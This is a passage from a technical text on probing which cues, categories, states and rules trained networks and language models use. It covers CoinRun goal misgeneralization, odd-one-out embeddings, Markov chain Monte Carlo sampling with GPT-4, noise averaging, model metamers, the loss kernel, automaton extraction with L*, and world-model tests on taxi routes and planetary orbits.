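When the system is an agent, the tester watches where it goes instead of which label it gives. CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. An agent that goes to the coin therefore earns the same reward on every training level as one that goes to the end of the level, so the tester can't tell them apart by the training objective.

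Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on levels with a coin at the end and then moved the coin. The agents kept their skill at avoiding obstacles, but they followed a proxy for the coin, generally ignoring the coin itself and running to the end of the level.

Reward alone is a poor measure in this test, because an agent heading for the end of the level will collect any coin in its path. Only levels where reaching the coin requires a detour can distinguish that agent from one that seeks the coin. Moving the coin also leaves some cues unseparated. An agent that always runs to the right and an agent that looks for the wall at the end behave identically unless the level ends on the left.

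Two years earlier, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had inspected a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They traced its estimate of future reward back to features in a hidden layer, and found some that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles. A coin in view raised the estimate. A reader could easily conclude from this that the agent was looking for coins.

The two studies used different agents, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the inspection result would also fit an agent that runs to the end of the level. Because every training level has a coin at the end, the coin is a very good predictor of reward, and a network that predicts reward should represent it whether or not it determines where the agent runs. Inspection found a feature and its effect on one output, the reward estimate. Only a level with the coin somewhere else shows which cue controls the agent's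 movement when the two conflict.

### When a cue test gives the wrong answer

A conflict test compares only the cues that the tester has listed. A classifier that seems to follow the ground in most of the pasted pictures may be following the colour of the light, which came with the ground. The tester can check for unlisted cues by removing every listed cue at once. If an X-ray network still does better than chance with the lungs, side markers and shoulders blacked out, it must be using something that isn't on the list. A large number of answers that follow neither cue can also be a sign of an unlisted cue, although the pictures may just be hard to recognise.

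Artificial inputs cause a different problem because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. They couldn't tell whether the networks needed texture or did badly because the pictures were so unfamiliar, so they turned to style transfer. But a cat with elephant skin is also unlike anything in ImageNet, so the network's answer may depend on accidents of training that have little effect on real photographs. Natural exceptions, such as the 20 cows on sand, avoid this problem, but there are seldom enough of them. Testing several copies of the network trained with different random seeds at least shows whether the answer is stable.

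Some cues can't be separated. Every triangle has both three straight sides and three corners, so no test input can show whether a classifier counts sides or corners in triangles. Other cues can be separated only partly. Shuffling pieces of a picture to disrupt its shape also breaks up any texture larger than the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues accept that shape and texture are too interdependent to isolate perfectly. A tester can still report how the system responds to a particular alteration, such as a 6 by 6 shuffle, without claiming to have isolated "shape".

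## Recovering categories from a system's choices and similarity judgements

Cue-conflict tests require a list of cues, but psychologists have long studied people's categories without one. They ask people which objects belong together, or present random stimuli and look for a pattern in the answers. Researchers now use these methods on trained systems, along with two newer ones that require access to activations or weights. The tester still chooses the objects and the question, but doesn't have to guess which properties the system uses.

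### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a system receives three items and picks the one least like the other two, which is the same as picking the most similar pair. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. There is no correct answer, so the choice depends on which properties the system weights most.

From many such choices, a researcher fits an embedding, with numbers $y_i$ for each item $i$. The fit adjusts the numbers until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the rule

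$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{y_i\cdot y_j}}{e^{y_i\cdot y_j}+e^{y_i\cdot y_k}+e^{y_j\cdot y_k}},$$

where $p(i,j)$ is the probability of pairing $i$ with $j$ when $k$ is the third item. The dot product $y_i\cdot y_j$ multiplies the two items' numbers on each dimension and adds up the results.

Take a brown dog, a brown teddy bear and a grey wolf. Suppose "animal" has a weight of 2 and "brown" a weight of 1, meaning that a shared property adds that amount to the pair's dot product:

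| Pair | Shared property | Dot product | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | animal | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Dog and bear | brown | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Bear and wolf | none | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

A researcher sees only the choices and must infer the weights from them. The difference between the weights of "animal" and "brown" is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the first two probabilities, which is 1 before rounding. Asking about these three items 1,000 times would give an estimate of this difference with a 95% margin of error of about 0.15. With 100 repetitions, the margin would be about 0.46.

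Repeating a triplet doesn't help if the system always gives the same answer. If it pairs the dog with the wolf every time, the researcher learns only that "animal" outweighs "brown". The researcher then has to estimate the sizes of the weights from many triplets with different third items.

The choices don't fix the dimensions either. In the example, the dog's numbers are $(\sqrt2,1)$, the bear's $(0,1)$ and the wolf's $(\sqrt2,0)$. Rotating all three by 45 degrees gives $(0.29,1.71)$, $(-0.71,0.71)$ and $(1,1)$. Every dot product stays the same, but neither new dimension corresponds to "animal" or "brown". Most fitting methods therefore don't allow negative numbers, which rules out this rotation because it makes the bear's first number negative. They also favour embeddings with many zeros. These restrictions tend to produce dimensions that people can name, but they are assumptions of the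 method, and a system's representation may not follow them.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares people with the image network VGG-16. The human data were 4.7 million choices, each among pictures of three objects from a set of 1,854. They cover a small sample of the roughly one billion possible triplets. The network data were 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

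VGG-16 only labels pictures, so researchers cannot ask it which of three is the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues instead took the activations in the layer before the output, computed the dot product for each pair in a triplet, and counted the pair with the largest dot product as the network's choice of the most similar two. Their method therefore needs access to activations. The researchers also chose the similarity measure, and another measure could have produced different choices.

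The fit gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, judged whether each concerned meaning (such as food) or appearance (such as roundness). Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while the network's more often concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias towards appearance, but it was weaker in CLIP, the model trained on captions.

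Some of the network's dimensions seemed to match human ones. Heatmaps, pictures generated to maximise a dimension, and edited photographs all largely supported the names people had given these dimensions. Comparing them directly with the human dimensions revealed differences that these checks had missed. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh. The network may have used cages as a proxy for animals, though the study didn't test this.

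Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time from each embedding and recalculated the probability of each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions. Two systems can therefore agree on which items belong together without having the same internal categories.

Language models can take the test, and the tester needs only their answers. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues fitted 66 easily interpreted dimensions separately to choices by ChatGPT-3.5 and by Gemini Pro Vision. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), an embedding with only three dimensions predicted 78% of the choices by GPT-3, a model from 2020, on triplets left out of the fit, about as accurate as the predictions for people. But GPT-3's similarities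 among closely related items were very different when the researchers estimated them with another task.

Predicting held-out choices is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The tester should also repeat the fit from different random starting points, as Mahner and colleagues did 32 times, and see which dimensions recur. A dimension that appears in only one fit, or only with one task, probably comes from the method.

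Keeping only the dimensions that are easy to name introduces another bias, because it tends to discard whatever is peculiar to the system. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that, across 162 image models, the dimensions that recurred were easier for people to interpret than those specific to one model. The recurring dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with 42% accuracy compared with 37% for the model-specific ones and 33% for guessing.

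### Drawing examples from a category

An embedding shows how items relate to one another, but not what the typical members of a category look like. Asking the system whether random examples belong to the category wastes most of the questions. If a category covers 1% of all colours, 2,000 questions about random colours will produce about 20 members.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* concentrates the questions on the part of the space where the category lies. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used it to find out which colours GPT-4 associates with objects such as strawberries. They wrote each colour as three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness, and used GPT-4 as the judge:

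1. Start with any colour, $x$.
2. Propose another colour, $x'$. In 90% of steps this is a small random change to $x$, and in the rest it is a random colour from the whole space.
3. Ask GPT-4 which of the two colours better matches a strawberry, with the options in random order.
4. Add the chosen colour to the list of samples, even if it is the old one again, and return to step 2 with that colour as $x$.

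Let $p(x)$ be the probability of colour $x$ in GPT-4's category for strawberries. The method assumes that GPT-4 accepts the proposal with probability

$$A(x\to x')=\frac{p(x')}{p(x)+p(x')}.$$

Suppose the chain visits each colour in proportion to $p$. The rate of moves from $x$ to $x'$ is $p(x)$ times the probability of proposing $x'$ times $A(x\to x')$. Proposals are equally likely in both directions, so this rate is proportional to $p(x)\,p(x')/(p(x)+p(x'))$, which stays the same when $x$ and $x'$ are swapped. Moves in the two directions therefore cancel, so the chain keeps visiting colours in proportion to $p$. For example, if one red is three times as probable as one pink, GPT-4 should choose the red in three quarters of direct comparisons, and the red should appear three times as often in the list. The large random jumps let the chain reach separate groups of colours.

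Zhu and colleagues ran four chains of 500 steps for each of six objects, a total of 12,000 questions, and needed only GPT-4's answers. To see whether the chains had run long enough, they compared the variation within chains with the variation between them. If chains that started in different places still cover different colours, the samples depend on the starting points and don't yet represent the category fairly.

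They compared the samples with human data using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For four of the six objects, Markov chain Monte Carlo came closer to the human distribution than three other ways of questioning GPT-4. But its distances ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, so the overlap was still small.

This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4's colour categories differ greatly from human ones. The researchers sorted each chain's 500 samples into 1,800 small boxes, so even two chains drawn from the same distribution would overlap imperfectly. The human samples also came from a different procedure, which averaged five people's answers at each step and so removed some of the natural spread.

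A more serious problem arises if the judge doesn't choose in the assumed way. If GPT-4 always picked the better colour, the chain would climb to a single best red and stay there, making the category look far too narrow. Milder versions of this are harder to notice. If the odds of each choice are the square of the ratio between the two probabilities, the chain samples from $p^2$, and the red appears nine times as often as the pink. A judge that always picks the first option makes the category look too broad. Because the order is random, it accepts half of all proposals, and the chain wanders over the whole space.

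Asking about each pair in both orders shows whether the judge favours the first option. If the judge chooses colour A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, the assumed rule implies that it chooses A over C with odds of 6 to 1. Odds that don't multiply in this way contradict the rule. But squared odds also multiply correctly (9 times 4 is 36), so choices can pass this check even if the recovered category is too narrow or too wide. The samples represent the category GPT-4 uses to answer questions about colour, and it may use a different one when it writes a story about strawberries.

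### Averaging random noise

*Reverse correlation* needs no examples of the category. The tester gives a classifier many images of random noise, sorts them by its answers, and averages each group. Some images happen to contain a little more of whatever the classifier responds to, and this remains after averaging.

The linear classifier from the earlier sections, with weights $(0.1,0.3)$ on shape and colour, shows why this works. Give it pairs of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and subtract the average input with answer $-1$ from the average input with answer $+1$. With many inputs, the difference approaches

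$$\bar n_{+}-\bar n_{-}=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

which is $(0.50,1.51)$ for $\sigma=1$. The tester recovers the 1 to 3 ratio of the weights from the answers alone.

The number of queries needed grows with the number of pixels. For a linear classifier with 784 equally important pixels, the difference would be about $0.057\sigma$ at each pixel, while the random error after $N$ images is about $2\sigma/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 images the error is $0.02\sigma$, so the pattern starts to stand out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the same clarity would take about 1.9 million images.

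This rough estimate fits the results in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019), which tested a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels with 99.2% accuracy. The averages began to resemble digits after about 10,000 noise images, and after a million the averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. Most of the noise images received the label "8". The method needs only the system's labels. *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* also worked from labels, using a network's three most probable labels for each stimulus to reconstruct the visual features the network associated with ten common concepts.

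How recognisable an average looks is a poor guide to how well it captures a category. Borji and Lin used the averages as templates, giving each test digit the label of the template with which it had the largest dot product. The convolutional network's templates were right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Averages from a linear classifier (logistic regression) didn't look like digits at all, yet they were right 47.6% of the time. For a network trained on small colour photographs, the averages didn't resemble the objects but were still right 23.7% of the time.

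White noise rarely looks like a photograph, so a classifier may never assign any of it to some classes. Borji and Lin therefore built noise from patterns common in real pictures and gave a million such images to networks trained on ImageNet. One large network still never assigned 564 of its 1,000 labels, and another never assigned 998. Structured noise can also leave its own structure in the averages. If the stimuli contain faint traces of digits, some digit-like shapes may appear whatever the classifier does. Shuffling the answers among the stimuli and averaging again shows how much of the pattern comes from the stimuli alone.

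Averaging can also miss inputs that a classifier depends on. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when two input numbers have the same sign. Both numbers are positive in half of the "yes" inputs and negative in the other half, so each averages to zero, as it does for "no". The averages don't reveal these two numbers, although the classifier's answer depends only on them. The tester can find them by checking how numbers vary together within each group of answers. Borji and Lin describe a version of this check from neuroscience but used only averages in their experiments.

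### Inputs that a system treats as the same

A category also has members that no tester would think to include. A researcher can find them by taking an ordinary input and searching for a very different one that produces the same representation. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such inputs *model metamers*, after colour mixtures that differ physically but look identical to people.

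Metamers are easy to calculate for the linear classifier. The inputs $(1,3)$ and $(10,0)$ both score 1, although the second has ten times as much shape and no colour. The classifier can't distinguish them because changes along the direction $(3,-1)$ don't affect the score. Researchers call this an *invariance*. Nobody can read off a deep network's invariances so directly, so Feather and colleagues searched for metamers by gradient descent. They recorded a photograph's activations at one stage of a network, then started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to bring its activations closer to the recorded ones, keeping the network's weights fixed. Once the activations match at one stage, they match at all later stages, and so does the final answer.

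In one study, people sorted metamers made for ten image networks into 16 categories. They recognised many metamers from early stages. For the latest stages, their accuracy was close to chance and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks classified them just like the original photographs. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results. Late-stage metamers were also hard to recognise when networks were trained without labels, or on ImageNet pictures repainted to reduce texture bias, so that bias can't explain why the networks treat metamers like the photographs. Training on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, made the metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage ones were still harder than natural images.

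Many of the invariances seem to be specific to one network. Metamers that other networks couldn't recognise were generally unrecognisable to people too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also supports this, since metamers made to match several networks at once could look natural even at late layers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs instead of images or sounds.

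An unrecognisable metamer proves that the network's category includes that input, but not that most of the category looks like noise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different, gradient-free search to find images that a network's late layers treat as equivalent to a photograph. These images were further from the original than metamers were, yet other networks recognised them far more often. Feather and colleagues had tried several ways of adjusting the pixels, but people recognised the results poorly in every case, and a penalty that favoured smooth images helped only partly. The set of equivalent inputs is probably huge, and each search finds a different part of it. How a network treats odd noise patterns may also matter little if it is only ever given photographs.

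The method requires access to the network's activations and, if the search uses gradient descent, its gradients. Each metamer needs its own search, with a forward and backward pass through the network at every step. About twenty people judged the results in each experiment. The main technical failure is an incomplete match, in which an image is mistaken for a metamer even though the network represents it differently from the original. To guard against this, Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of natural inputs, and if the network gave both inputs the same label.

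### Similarity measured from the weights

Similarity between activations doesn't show whether a network processes two inputs with the same weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measure this by changing the weights slightly, many times, and recording how the loss on each input rises and falls. If the losses on two inputs change together, those inputs probably depend on the same weights. The *loss kernel* is the covariance

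$$K(z,z')=\operatorname{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big],$$

where $\ell(z;w)$ is the loss on input $z$ with weights $w$. The changed weights $w$ stay near the trained ones and keep the total loss low.

Suppose a classifier has one weight for shape and another for colour. When the shape weight changes, the losses on two inputs that contain only shape will move together, but the loss on an input that contains only colour won't change. Adam and colleagues proved that the covariance between the losses on two tasks is zero whenever the tasks depend on entirely separate weights. They then trained a small transformer to add and divide modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation. The kernel separated the two operations almost completely, and it put divisions of zero in a small separate group. The test was fairly easy because the vocabularies already separated the tasks, and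 the researchers don't know whether the network uses separate weights for them.

They also applied the kernel to Inception-v1, the image network in which Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. Pictures with strongly correlated losses often shared a colour, texture, shape or subject. For example, a picture of a fluffy fur coat was close to pictures of fluffy animals. Across 10,000 test pictures, the groups broadly followed WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. During training, animals separated from other things first, dogs formed a group soon afterwards, and finer groups appeared later. Saxe and colleagues showed mathematically that linear networks learn in a similar order, from broad categories to narrow ones.

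This method needs the most access, since the tester must have the weights, the training data and the labels. For the ImageNet result, Adam and colleagues drew 7,500 sets of weights and computed the loss for each set on all 10,000 pictures. This took three hours on four high-end graphics processors.

Some of the similarity can come from the labels alone. A change to the output layer's weights can raise or lower the loss on every picture with the same label, even if the network has learned nothing about those pictures. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network this way, so they removed links between pictures with the same label before drawing their maps. Running the method on an untrained network is a useful check, because any groups that appear there can't be learned categories.

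The results also depend on how far the weights may move. When Adam and colleagues allowed larger changes, a picture's nearest neighbours tended to share its colour, while with smaller changes those neighbours tended to be close to it in WordNet. Both patterns could reflect something about the network, so it would be circular to choose the setting that best matches WordNet and then cite the match as evidence. A tester can avoid this by fixing the setting beforehand or reporting the groups at several settings.

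## Recovering a system's rules and hidden states by querying it

Some systems read sequences, such as the letters of a word, the moves of a game or the turns of a route. Their internal categories include groups of histories (the sequences read so far) as well as groups of single inputs. For example, two chess openings can reach the same position by different moves, and a program that follows the game correctly should treat them alike from then on. A group of histories that a system treats alike is called a *state*, and a tester can often find a system's states from its answers to queries.

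### When two histories belong to one state

Suppose a network reads strings made of the letters a and b, and accepts or rejects each string. Two histories $u$ and $v$ belong to the same state if no continuation separates them:

$$u\sim v\quad\text{if and only if}\quad f(uw)=f(vw)\ \text{for every continuation } w,$$

where $f$ is the network's answer and $w$ may be empty. If the network accepts exactly the strings with an even number of a's, then "a" and "aaab" belong to one state, because adding the same letters to both always gives the same answer. "a" and "aa" belong to different states, because the network rejects the first and accepts the second. The question of which situations a system treats alike therefore becomes a series of questions about single strings.

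John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that if the number of such groups is finite, a *deterministic finite automaton* can reproduce all the answers. This is a machine with a finite set of states, a table giving the next state for each current state and letter, and a list of the states in which it accepts. The smallest automaton that gives the right answers has exactly one state for each group, so the rule about even numbers needs two states.

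Comparing only the next answer is not enough to tell states apart, as in the earlier example of a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Some states give different answers only after a long continuation.

### Angluin's algorithm on a small network

Nobody can try every continuation, but Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) showed that two kinds of query are enough to recover any rule a finite automaton can follow. A *membership query* runs the system on one string and records the answer. An *equivalence query* proposes a whole automaton and asks whether it always agrees with the system. If it doesn't, the reply must include a string on which they differ, called a *counterexample*. Her algorithm, L\*, constructs the Myhill–Nerode groups step by step, according to *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025).

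Suppose designers want a network to accept strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's, but train it only on the seven strings of at most two letters. The network gets all seven right, but it has learned to accept all strings except those with exactly one a. No training string has more than two a's, so the two rules agree on all of them.

L\* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each test ending. An entry is 1 if the network accepts the history followed by the ending. At first the only ending is the empty string.

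1. The network accepts the empty string and "b" but rejects "a". The entry for "a" is new, so "a" becomes a second state.
2. The network accepts "aa" and rejects "ab". Both entries match existing states, so the table is complete. The algorithm proposes an automaton with two states, in which every a switches the state and b changes nothing. This is exactly the rule that the designers intended.
3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa", which the network accepts and the proposed automaton rejects.
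4. The automaton had put "aa" in the same state as the empty string. Adding an "a" separates them, because the network accepts "aaa" but rejects "a". The algorithm therefore adds "a" as a second test ending and fills in the new column.

| History | No ending | Ending "a" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | no a's |
| a | 0 | 1 | one a |
| aa | 1 | 1 | two or more a's |
| b | 1 | 0 | no a's |
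| ab | 0 | 1 | one a |
| aaa | 1 | 1 | two or more a's |
| aab | 1 | 1 | two or more a's |

The rows for the empty string, "a" and "aa" are all different, so the network has three states where the intended rule has two. The last four rows match earlier ones and supply the remaining transitions. The new automaton agrees with the network on every string, and filling in the table required querying only eleven different strings.

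The equivalence query revealed the mistake. A tester who compared the first proposal with the network only on the training strings would have found no difference and concluded that the network had learned the intended rule. The two rules disagree on 49% of random ten-letter strings.

For a neural network, nobody can answer an equivalence query with certainty. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls such queries almost always infeasible in practice and describes random sampling as the substitute. If an automaton and the system disagreed on 1% of strings, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 random strings would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Passing such a test is good evidence that disagreements are rare, but only among strings drawn in the same way.

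### Recurrent networks with perfect test scores

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) applied L\* to recurrent networks. They could answer membership queries just by running the network. To look for counterexamples, they built a second, rougher automaton by dividing the space of the network's state vectors (its activations after each symbol) into regions, starting with a single region.

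They ran the network on any string about which the rough automaton and the L\* automaton disagreed. If the L\* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and continued. The search uses the network's activations, but the network's answers settle every disagreement. Each separate state in the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in how the network treats some strings. The automaton can still miss a state, as the first proposal did in the example with a's.

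The method recovered the intended rule for each of seven simple benchmark languages, taking under two seconds per language. It also recovered exactly the intended rule from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata.

The search for counterexamples found mistakes in networks trained on harder languages. Two networks learned to recognise strings with balanced parentheses from about 44,600 examples each, with up to 11 levels of nesting, and both classified all their training examples correctly. Each automaton proposed by L\* handled parentheses up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. For one of the networks, a late counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Random sampling found no such string in the same 400 seconds, and it produced automata that handled only two or three levels, compared with eight for the other search.

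Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. The test strings probably did not reveal this because they came from the same source as the training strings, where the invalid examples were valid addresses with a few characters changed.

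The search did not recover this network's rule. After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes the network. They report that whenever a network has failed to learn its intended language properly, the search soon finds errors and the automaton then grows until time runs out. The method is therefore better at showing that a network has learned the wrong rule than at describing that rule.

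Transformers have no state vector that passes from one symbol to the next, so researchers disagree about how to adapt the method. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first models the transformer's internal dynamics as a machine with continuous states, then runs L\* on that machine. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that this approach trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so the automaton describes the recurrent network instead. The objection matters most when the aim is to find the transformer's mistakes, because the recurrent network may not share them.

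### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A language model gives probabilities for the next token instead of accepting or rejecting strings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each token in it a probability above 1%. They assume the tester knows the true automaton, which they call the *world model*, and test whether the language model's states match the automaton's.

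The usual test checks only whether the model's most probable next token is legal, so a model can score well without tracking the state of the game. For example, suppose two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

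Vafa and colleagues derive two better measures from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. *Compression* tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. *Distinction* uses two histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the shortest continuations valid after the first history but not the second that the model also allows only after the first. Its precision is the share of the continuations the model allows only after the first history that are in fact valid only after the first.

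To test the measures, the researchers took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections, and generated a route for each ride as a list of directions such as "north, east, east". They trained transformers to predict the next direction from the origin, the destination and the directions so far. The three training sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

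| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes did very well by ordinary standards. For pairs of places not in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could predict the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when two histories led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model usually allowed different continuations.

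The last column shows a practical consequence. The researchers replaced some of a model's turns with random legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

The training objective helps to explain this. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so training on shortest routes did not determine how the model would behave after one. Random walks do contain wrong turns. Results were similar for the board game Othello, where a model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and one trained on computer-generated games scored 98%.

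The model trained on random walks handled detours well, but it too was inconsistent. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared longer continuations. The test's strictness could explain part of this drop, because a pair of histories fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations fails. If 2% of continuations failed at random, about 45% of pairs would fail. However, Vafa and colleagues report that the number of samples made little difference, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in particular pairs. The 1% threshold can also exaggerate differences, since a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another counts as allowed after the first and forbidden after the second.

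The researchers also drew a map from 6,400 routes generated by this model, using real streets where possible and adding others only when a route required them. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, it was much closer to the real one. The model's errors are therefore unlike occasional mistakes by a system with an accurate map. Still, many different maps would fit the same routes, so the drawing illustrates the inconsistency and does not reproduce a map stored in the model.

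### Extrapolating from a few new examples

A model may use one set of categories for the task it was trained on and another when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test the second case by studying a model's *inductive bias*, meaning the functions it tends to learn when the data leave several open. Their *inductive bias probe* starts from a list of candidate states. In its simplest form, it has these steps:

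1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model further on 100 histories with these labels (*fine-tuning*).
3. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

No single set of predictions is right or wrong, because the labels of states that don't appear in the 100 examples are open. But if the model groups histories by the candidate states, histories in the same state should get the same prediction each time. Histories in different states should often get different ones. The two measures are

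$$R=\Pr\big[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\,\big|\,\text{same state}\big],\qquad D=1-\Pr\big[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\,\big|\,\text{different states}\big],$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is a copy's prediction for history $x$. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, since a model that predicts 1 for everything has a perfect $R$ and a useless $D$.

One test used walks along a line of five positions, where each move is left, right or stay. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. Five kinds of network learned to predict moves, and all of them chose legal moves every time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 on $R$ and 0.68 on $D$, while an LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

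The researchers suspected that the models were grouping histories by which moves were legal next. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves. Positions 2 and 4 differ only after a longer continuation, because "right, right" is legal from position 2 but not from position 4. The transformer's $D$ was 0.63 for positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for the others. In Othello the values were 0.46 and 0.63, a larger gap. All five kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned models to predict the Othello board, many of the wrongly predicted boards still had exactly the right legal moves.

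These gaps show only a partial tendency to merge states. They are also compatible with Shai and colleagues' finding that a transformer represented distinctions it did not need to predict the next token, because a model may represent such distinctions without using them when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues' best-known test comes from physics. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, to test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

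In the first test, the model received 1% of the true force vectors along orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, it predicted the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. The force depends on the planet's mass, but the planet's path reveals almost nothing about that mass, so the fine-tuning data included two true force values from every test orbit. Within each orbit, the force varied only with distance.

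The researchers analysed the predictions with *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple predictor with access to the true masses and positions, the search found the correct law in all five samples.

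Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. Their experiment shows only that the model did not extrapolate by Newton's law, not that it had learned five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so it would also return a different one for each sample if the predictions followed no simple pattern.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the model's design. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the input marked neighbouring tokens as close together. Even after training, a linear map from the tokens' representations to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates, and they added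 noise to the training inputs because small errors otherwise build up quickly when a model predicts many steps ahead.

They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position model Keplerian and the two-position model Newtonian.

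Newton's law explains why two positions are enough. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2F(r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $F$ is the force per unit of mass. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2 and units in which the force at that distance is 1. If the last two positions were $(0.980,-0.199)$ and $(1,0)$, the formula gives $(0.980,0.199)$, which is correct to three decimal places.

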